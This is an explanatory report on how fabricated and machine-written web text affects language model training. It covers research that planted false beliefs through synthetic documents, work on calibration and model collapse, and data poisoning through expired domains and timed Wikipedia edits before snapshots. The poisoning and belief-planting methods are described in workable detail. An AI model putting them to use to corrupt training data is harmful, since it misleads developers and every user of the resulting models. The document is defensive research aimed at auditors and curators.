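| An altered earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly kept | No, in three of five cases |
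| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Yes |
| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Yes |

The last column comes from a separate test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had planted 20 false and 20 true claims. The test was stricter than the standard probe because they trained the classifier specifically to find planted falsehoods. A "yes" doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that difference.

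The gravity claim shows why one test isn't enough. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the model believed the claim or that it didn't, depending on the test.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which claims the model would assert after training. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. These probabilities explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive.

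An invented disease like bixonimania is probably among the easier fabrications to plant. Nobody writes that a disease doesn't exist until someone has claimed that it does, so at first nothing in the corpus contradicts it. The same is true of an invented flood in a small town, whereas thousands of correct pages contradict a fabricated claim about the boiling point of water.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would help Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reject fabricated claims it had learned. They told it to look for contradictions with what else it knew, but up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. The model that had learned the wrong baking temperature sometimes recalled that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

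Models trained only on paraphrases of one description repeated the claim about as readily when asked directly as models trained on more varied documents, but they were much less likely to use it in other tasks. Spun copies of a single article might therefore be enough to make a model repeat a claim, while many different pages written as if the claim were true could also affect its answers on other subjects. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used actual spun pages.

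These results provide little evidence about how much fabricated text on the web it takes to change a model. Half of the training documents were about a single claim, and the effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues also departed from the usual order of training by adding the false claims after instruction tuning, so no later stage could weaken them. Graf and colleagues trained on the biased text first, and instruction tuning then removed most of its effect.

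Sutradhar and Roger ran newer experiments, mostly on Qwen3-8B. To get a single model that would accept any claim marked in its prompt, they trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim before each document. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, the share of answers that counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. Claims that contradict basic knowledge remained hard to plant, which confirms that plausibility matters.

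They also found that, as a side effect, models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They asked the models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real. The researchers had made up some of the fictional ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. The models' scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, so standard tests would again have missed the damage. The training used a high concentration of false text (10,000 documents on one claim), and it is unclear whether fabricated text has a similar effect when it is spread much more thinly, as it is on the web.

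### When documents contradict each other

Documents in a real corpus often disagree, and a model might favour the true version of a claim even if the false version is equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another they followed from a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

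Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution can mislead. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and the errors for similar problems take ten different forms. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct solution is always more probable than the wrong one it is compared with, even though the model has no bias toward the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. On this measure, this model scores exactly 50%.

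With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, rather than the 87.4% estimated from the simple comparison. With a consistent false rule, the correct solutions got 49.3% after Krestnikov adjusted for differences in length, so the model showed no preference. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a consistent false rule.

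When the errors were consistent, the model usually preferred the more frequent version. If the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false version in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it preferred the false version in 90%. When the errors were random, the correct solutions kept some advantage even when they were outnumbered. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the model gave the correct solution a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

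Krestnikov also tested a consistent error in real text by swapping names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models again showed no preference for the true version.

An exception to this pattern was a different single false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution. The correct solutions beat it with 55.6%. Consistency alone therefore can't explain which errors persist, and Krestnikov leaves the question open.

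If the pattern holds for ordinary text, different false dates for the same flood, each invented by a different chatbot, would do less harm than one false date repeated on many sites. But scraping and rewording can spread any one of those dates across many sites. Deduplication is therefore useful against false claims as well as memorisation, to the extent that it catches the copies.

The experiments also leave out the wider range of contradicting text that helps real models reject falsehoods. In Krestnikov's corpora, the false rule conflicted only with the correct solutions to the same problems. A false law of gravity conflicts with textbooks, descriptions of satellite orbits and worked examples throughout the web, which may be why Slocum and colleagues found it so hard to plant. If so, a model rejects a falsehood when enough of its other training text contradicts it, and most local or obscure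 claims aren't contradicted in this way.

### Learning which sources to trust

The training objective has no term for who wrote a text, but a model could still learn to discount unreliable sources. If statements in one kind of document help to predict other documents more reliably than statements in another kind do, the model would predict text better by learning more from the first kind. This idea builds on three studies from 2023 and 2024.

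In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed that models learn to recognise groups of writers. Articles from the BBC and the New York Times share a formal style and many facts, so a model could treat them as the work of one type of writer, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. (The term is unrelated to fake personas.) When a question resembles contexts where such writers appear, the model would answer as they would, even on subjects where it has seen little of their work.

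They first looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Before the model had written a word, a probe could predict somewhat better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by people. But many questions in this test rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so part of the increase may come from the model learning to say no. On a different set of common misconceptions, the increase from 54% to 59% was within the margin of error.

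Their second experiment tested where such a persona could come from. They trained a tiny model on equations from four invented authors. Each arithmetic operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two authors were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each author was right about different operators. In the first version, a probe could more easily predict whether the model was about to answer correctly. The model could form a general representation of a truthful author only if the truthful authors had something in common.

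Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record affects how much a model learns from it later. They worked with a model of 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them. Separate definitions stated which alias belonged to whom. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
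2. They trained the model on new definitions with both tags, without any questions. All of these definitions were correct.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage. The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It was also inconsistent. In one test the model learned more from a new tag than from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

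In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model can store when seven eighths of its training data is junk. The junk greatly reduced storage unless they trained for much longer. The loss was smaller when they marked the useful documents with a special token, much as a domain name like wikipedia.org might. With the marks, the model stored as much after 300 exposures to each fact as it would have after 100 exposures without junk. The marks helped the model learn from the useful documents despite the junk. But because the junk was random information, the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to recognise false claims.

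These studies used artificial tags, tiny models or fine-tuning. Later work suggests that real source information is useful in pretraining, but has hardly tested reliability. *MAPLE* reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the origin of news text, mostly from the web address, and suggests that the same method would work for publication dates or types of source. However, it tested whether models could give the right answer for a particular country, but not whether they could reject a wrong one. Gao and colleagues, who trained models with domain names, didn't test reliability either.

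The closest experiment to fake personas is a smaller test by Slocum and colleagues. They had a language model make small changes to their synthetic documents to produce several versions:

- one with well-known, credible people and institutions
- one with believable fictional people and institutions
- one with no named people, institutions or other marks of credibility
- one in everyday language instead of technical terms

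The first three versions planted the false claims equally well, so in this setting an expert, real or invented, did not make the documents more effective. Everyday language made them somewhat less effective on some tests, but this change altered much more of the text, so the cause is uncertain. The result may not apply to pretraining, where a model trains on far more sources. The documents also never contradicted one another, so nothing in them required the model to favor a credible source over a doubtful one.

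If pretraining taught models to weigh sources, they would probably show it when reading sources in a prompt, but the evidence is mostly discouraging. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, reports that recent models struggled to discard untrustworthy documents. It argues that this is unsurprising, because pretraining without source information leaves models little to go by except superficial differences in style.

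*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* compared 13 models up to GPT-5. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sources. A model can assess whether a claim is true using information it already has about the subject, so this improvement doesn't require any information about sources.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions along with a prediction from a source whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. Both models shifted substantially towards the predicted answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, and even when it was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. A stated accuracy of 1% also shifted their answers more than one of 5%.

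Given this evidence, a corpus builder can't count on the model to tell reliable pages from unreliable ones. The evidence doesn't prove that models fail to discount bad sources during training, because learning from a text and reading it in a prompt are different processes.

### What fake personas would do to such a cue

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on text by both reliable real authors and unreliable invented ones, so the effect has to be inferred from the studies above.

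Most authors write too few pages for a model to learn how reliable each one is. A model that learned to give some authors' claims more weight would have to rely on features that many authors share, such as a medical title, a hospital affiliation or a technical style, and fake personas imitate these features.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages by real doctors, of which 95% are accurate, and someone adds 500 pages by invented doctors, of which 60% are accurate. Of the 1,500 pages with a doctor's byline, 1,250 (83%) are now accurate. A model that can't tell the two groups apart would have reason to treat each page as 83% likely to be accurate, which is too high for the invented doctors' pages and too low for the real doctors' pages.

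Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw both effects on a small scale when they made their tags imperfectly reliable. The weaker the link between a tag and the truth, the less the model distinguished between the tags. When the link was strong, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more readily than true definitions with the distrusted one. If web authorship works like these tags, a model would absorb fake doctors' claims most readily when there were only a few fakes among many real doctors, and a large number of fakes would make it stop favoring claims attributed to doctors.

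Slocum and colleagues' result suggests a milder outcome. If named experts don't influence models, a fake persona gains nothing from its title and doesn't harm real doctors. Its false claims would still do as much harm as those on an unsigned page.

An auditor can't yet tell which of these is closer to the truth for a large model, but in either case it makes sense to keep each page's domain name with its text. An invented urologist can copy a real urologist's style and title, but the domain name still shows which site published the page. Developers could use it to trace a suspect claim to its publisher, and it might help the model distinguish a hospital's pages from a content farm's.

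## Estimating the effect on calibration and variety

A model that has learned a false claim can still warn the user if it gives the claim a low probability. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Fabricated pages could worsen calibration by making false claims look well supported. If many of the pages are machine-written and resemble one another, they could also make the model's writing less varied.

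### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts a model's answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Take 20 answers in two bands:

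| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.13, where 0 is perfect calibration. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question scores 0 but is right only a quarter of the time, so ECE needs to be reported along with accuracy.

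ECE, like a benchmark score, can hide a serious problem with one subject. If a model gives false answers with 90% confidence to 10 of 1,000 questions, those ten add at most 0.009 to the overall ECE. An auditor should therefore also calculate ECE for the suspect subject alone.

For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence in each option is the probability it gives to that option's letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and had another language model group them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

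### Why confidence follows the corpus

Nobody trains base models to report their confidence, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. They argue that correcting miscalibration is an easy way for a model to improve. If a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60%, it could predict text better by lowering its confidence there. Training should make this correction if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Models often can't predict this when they reason at length first, and in those cases their calibration was unreliable. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only parts of this argument, but their experiments are consistent with it.

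In pretraining, however, the "right" answer is whatever comes next in the text, whether or not it is true. Pretraining therefore calibrates a model to its corpus, and to the truth only where the corpus is mostly correct.

Suppose a flood closed the mill, but nine pages carry copies of one article that gives the cause as a fire, and only a tenth page gives the correct cause. For simplicity, assume the model's confidence in each claim equals the share of pages that contain it.

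| Corpus | Pages for fire (false) | Pages for flood (true) | Confidence in fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| After deduplication, if the nine are exact copies | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After deduplication, if the nine are spun versions that escape it | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Before deduplication, the model would answer ten questions like this one with 90% confidence and get them all wrong. Afterwards it would be 50% confident and, if it broke ties at random, right about half the time, so its ECE on these questions would fall from 0.90 to about 0. But deduplication also lowers the model's confidence in true claims that have been copied. If nine sites had reprinted the correct article, its confidence in the flood would fall from 90% to 50%.

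This example is only an illustration. A real model also learns from other pages about mills, and its confidence needn't match a count of pages. Deduplication is also often less complete than in this example. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately for the final FineWeb corpus, so an article that stayed online through five snapshots could appear five times.

Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematics solutions come closest to testing this. When half the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models gave the correct ones about half the probability, as expected from the simplified example. Models of the same sizes trained without any false solutions gave the correct ones 96% to 99%.

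The type of error also mattered. In one corpus, a single digit of the problem determined which of about ten wrong answers appeared. The correct solution's share, measured against all the wrong answers the error generator could produce, then fell to between 43% and 45%. Krestnikov couldn't determine whether these models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less sure of the correct one. A study of calibration would have to distinguish between the two.

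No published experiment appears to have measured ECE before and after adding fabricated pages to a training corpus. The claim that such pages make a model confidently wrong therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence like Krestnikov's.

### Confident errors from a corpus without errors

Even a corpus with no false statements produces a model that makes them. OpenAI's paper on hallucination, with Adam Kalai as lead author, explains this by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write badly:

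error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − a small term − miscalibration

The small term is the ratio of valid to invalid answers, which is very low for a birthday. Spelling follows patterns that make valid and invalid answers easy to tell apart, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

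The paper also estimates how often this should happen, using the facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If many birthdays appear only once, many others are probably missing from the corpus. A calibrated model gives these missing birthdays some probability, but it can only guess the dates, and nearly every guess is wrong. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

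The exact theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, the minimum is about 19%. The rule is therefore informative only for very large collections of facts.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the theory, finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data.

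These theorems assume that everything in the corpus is true. OpenAI expects higher error rates for real corpora and mentions "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause, but doesn't analyse it. Still, the theory suggests why copied falsehoods are a separate problem. A model has to guess about rare facts, but it can learn a false claim that appears on nine pages as firmly as a true one. Counting rare facts would therefore not detect such claims.

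Fake personas can also distort that count. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 biographical statements, 200 of them about people who appear only once. Adding 100 invented doctors with one statement each raises the share of such statements from 20% to 27%. But the extra errors the theory predicts would mostly be about obscure people like the invented doctors, and users may rarely ask about them.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an intervention that reduced hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated, concentrating probability on facts they had learned well. If the training data contained many copies of the same falsehoods, this intervention could make a model repeat them more often, because it would have learned some of them well too.

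### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can change a model's confidence enough to hide the effect of the corpus. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They used ten confidence bands and included the probability of every option, not only the chosen one.

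| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Tuned, in chat format: accuracy | Tuned, in chat format: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 63% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74% | 0.06 | 79% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 68% | 0.04 | 73% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49% | 0.06 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from the tuning, and the chat format added a little. The format mattered more when the researchers showed a model an answer and asked whether it was correct. On average, the models assigned "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher when the conversation presented the answer as their own than when the user had supplied it.

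An auditor who wants to measure the corpus's effect should test the base model. If only the tuned model is available, the comparison model needs the same post-training and the same prompts. Otherwise a difference in expected calibration error (ECE) could easily come from the tuning.

OpenAI blames part of the overconfidence on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a correct answer. This should discourage guesses about birthdays, but it wouldn't stop a model from repeating a copied falsehood in which it is 95% confident.

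### How rare cases disappear

Machine-written text can affect a model even if every statement in it is true. When models learn from the output of earlier models, generation after generation, they can gradually lose the variety of the original text. Researchers call this model collapse. It begins with rare cases:

1. People write 1,000 documents about why mills closed, and one of them blames subsidence.
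2. A model learns the frequency of each cause perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions subsidence is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.
3. The next model trains only on the new documents. If subsidence is missing from them, this model can't learn about it from the data.
4. The cycle repeats. Each generation can lose more causes, but none can recover a lost one.

The table gives the approximate chance that a cause has disappeared, assuming that every model copies frequencies perfectly.

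| Documents with this cause in the original 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent every pattern and training is imperfect. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the loss of rare cases "early collapse". In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original text and often has much less variety.

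They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The tuned model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, the next model trained on those continuations, and so on. Without any of the original text, later models predicted real Wikipedia text noticeably worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, predictions got only slightly worse. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some odd text that it would never have produced. Each model generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

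Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that old web pages stay online when new models are trained. They trained series of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the error stayed the same or fell.

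They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the error added by generation i is proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the error added by the first generation.

The language experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about the web. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data was machine-written and fairly uniform. Later models also had more text to train on because the data accumulated. Even if error doesn't rise, it may not be as low as possible. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a later result that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained purely on real data.

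### The dispute over "collapse"

Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some definitions require the error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error or the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

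Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on a mix of real and machine-written text to lose some rare material but not to fail catastrophically. They can't say how much would be lost or how quickly. Schaeffer had also worked on the reply to Shumailov, so this assessment isn't neutral, but others can check the reasoning. The group calculates, for example, that total collapse in a simple model would take a number of generations proportional to the size of the dataset, which for web text means trillions. But a rare fact can vanish in a single generation, as the table of mill closures shows.

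Later theory makes the outcome depend on where the text comes from and what one measures:

- *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs instead of averages over many, because developers can afford only one. In its experiment with recursive training, variety eventually disappeared with probability one.
- *Context Collapse* (2026) reports another team's proof that as little as 0.1% machine-written data can stop a model from improving further. Such a model would gain nothing from more data, but it needn't get worse.
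- *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that the cause is contamination from unstable sources, not machine-written data as such. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources.

The web also mixes the output of many models, whereas most early experiments used only one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that this variety helps. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) compared several sources with one using GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and included a control trained repeatedly on the same amount of real text. Its other experiments compared partial with full contamination. It is still an open question whether the patterns hold for larger models.

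It is therefore more useful for an auditor to ask which rare facts, dialects or subjects the model must cover, and whether enough human-written text on them remains in the corpus. Asking whether the model will collapse is too vague.

### Evidence from web text

Models trained on real web text have so far not shown the failures that the recursive experiments might lead us to expect. Hugging Face, which published FineWeb, trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Each model was trained on 27 billion tokens of filtered and deduplicated text. Some snapshots produced much better models than others, and the last few produced particularly good ones.

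To see whether machine-written text could explain the differences between snapshots, the team counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. More machine-written text thus coincided with good results, but the team found no conclusive explanation for the differences. It concluded only that such text didn't seem to do drastic harm, and warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

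The newest snapshots in the check date from around the beginning of 2024, when machine-written pages were much rarer than they are now. The models' scores also came from standard benchmarks, which don't measure calibration or the loss of rare facts.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that low-quality web text does less harm as training runs grow. It projects that with enough computing power, models trained on raw Common Crawl text would outperform models trained on filtered text. For some filters, this would take up to about 10³⁰ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴, roughly a millionth as many. The paper's data came from before 2023 and probably contained little machine-written text, so the result is weak evidence about today's web.

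The evidence that the input is becoming less varied is more direct. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written and AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but found no significant narrowing of writing style. A model trained on such pages would learn from a narrower range of content even in the first generation, before any recursion. Repeating Hugging Face's check on snapshots from 2026, with ECE and questions about rare facts added to the benchmarks, would show whether this already affects models.

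## Expired domains and pages that change after they are checked

A web page can change after a curator, the person or group that assembles a dataset, has checked it. Anyone who later downloads the page from the same address may train on something the curator never saw. The page may even have a new owner, because people rent domain names, such as example.org, for fixed periods, and once they stop paying, anyone else can register the name.

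### Datasets that consist of addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and publishing them could violate copyright or privacy. LAION-5B, for example, lists more than five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. CommonPool lists 12.8 billion, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that everyone who wants to use it must scrape the web again.

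Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how this arrangement can fail. Suppose a dataset includes a photo from the plumber's page on frozen pipes:

1. The curator records the photo's address and its caption, "thawing a frozen pipe".
2. The plumber retires and stops paying for the domain.
3. Someone else registers the domain and puts a different picture at the same address.
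4. A developer downloads the dataset and gets the new picture with the old caption.

The new owner controls only the picture, because the caption is part of the published list.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that all of them were exposed. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, returned no record of it. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

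| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% |

Older datasets generally had more images on expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M's curators spent nearly a year collecting it, and some domains expired during that time. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could buy cheaply.

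At 2023 prices, 60 US dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for a year. To test whether such a small share could affect a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted pictures in 60% of cases. The experiment did not measure how much text it takes to change a language model.

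### Measuring the exposure without harming anyone

A changed image affects only people who download it after the change, so the risk depends on whether anyone still downloads the images on these lists. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading tools skip. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the name to anyone who had let it lapse by accident. The researchers' institution classed the study as exempt from full ethical review.

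The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To isolate dataset downloads, the researchers counted an IP address only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for one dataset and those images made up at least half of its requests to their domains. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 of 2,401 IP addresses met both conditions.

By this count, people downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spreads a download over several internet addresses or takes only part of a list, which is how most people use the largest datasets.

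Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found and gave them a defence, which several have since adopted.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Their second finding concerns text from Wikipedia, which asks people not to crawl the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. Many language model corpora include these snapshots. Suppose someone changes the cause of the mill's closure from a flood to a fire, and a volunteer reverts the edit 20 minutes later. If the article is copied into a snapshot during those 20 minutes, that snapshot will permanently contain the false cause. The next snapshot will be correct, but a developer who has already downloaded the first will still have the error.

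Ordinary vandalism can enter a snapshot this way by chance. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned that someone might predict when an article's snapshot would be taken and edit the article just before. They estimated that such edits could have entered the snapshot in 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. In other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 languages they examined were more exposed than English. Corpora in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

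Nobody could realistically alter that many articles at once, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The percentages are more useful read as the chance that a single bad edit would get through. They are still rough, because the researchers made no edits of their own and inferred the speed of corrections from 18 months of public edit history. That history shows how long vandalism lasted when someone noticed it, but not how much went unnoticed.

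### What carries over to language models

The finding about Wikipedia applies directly to language models, but the one about address lists applies only partly. Common Crawl stores the pages it fetches, and developers download those copies. If the plumber's domain gets a new owner in 2022, the 2019 snapshot still contains the original advice on frozen pipes. Only crawls after the change can pick up the new owner's pages.

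A corpus that combines many snapshots can contain pages from both the old and new owners of a domain. Because a domain name identifies a publisher only for a certain period, developers need to store the capture date with each document as well as the name. Otherwise, a developer who trusts a domain because of its older pages will also trust the new owner's pages.

Lists of web addresses still matter for models that learn from images or video as well as text. LAION's *Open by default*, a catalogue of the organisation's projects, lists a dataset with 1.3 billion video addresses. The videos are on particular platforms whose domains are unlikely to expire, but individual videos can disappear.

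Carlini and colleagues later added three datasets from 2023 to their measurements. The share of listed items on expired domains was 0.09% for OBELISC, 0.14% for MMC4-FF and 0.24% for Falcon RefinedWeb. Falcon RefinedWeb's publishers distribute the text itself, so its figure presumably concerns the images it links to. There appears to be no newer measurement of expired domains in training data, but the shares for these datasets have probably risen as more domains have expired.

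### Hashes, and the honest changes they reject

The defence against changed files is a cryptographic hash. Like the hashes used in deduplication, it turns a file into a short number, but it is also designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same number. The curator publishes a hash for each image, and the downloading program discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

This check also rejects harmless changes, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the images that Conceptual Captions 3M's addresses led to in 2018 and in 2023:

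| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original download, 2018 | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and identical | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

Checking images against their hashes reportedly shrinks this dataset to a third of its size. Part of that loss comes from 0.4 million images that had already disappeared. The check would reject 62% of the images still online, and most of those would be usable if most of the changes are harmless.

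COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes instead, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. Checking images against these hashes keeps more of the data but doesn't reliably protect against deliberate changes.

A hash shows only whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. If a domain changed owners between the original crawl and the hashing, the hash matches the new owner's picture. A matching hash also doesn't mean that anyone has looked at the picture or confirmed that its caption is true.

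Checking a hash of a whole web page would probably reject even more pages that changed for legitimate reasons, because advertisements and dates change constantly. For text, hashing the stored corpus files makes more sense. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes a small image dataset, recommends identifying each version by a hash of its exact contents. Any change then produces a new identifier, so users can confirm that their copy is the one used in a given paper.

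### What maintainers have adopted

Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of the image contents: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) published hashes with CommonPool from the start and cited the work of Carlini and colleagues as the reason.

The hashes LAION had computed to guard against poisoning also helped it remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found such links. LAION (2024) compared the hashes with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without having to open any of them.

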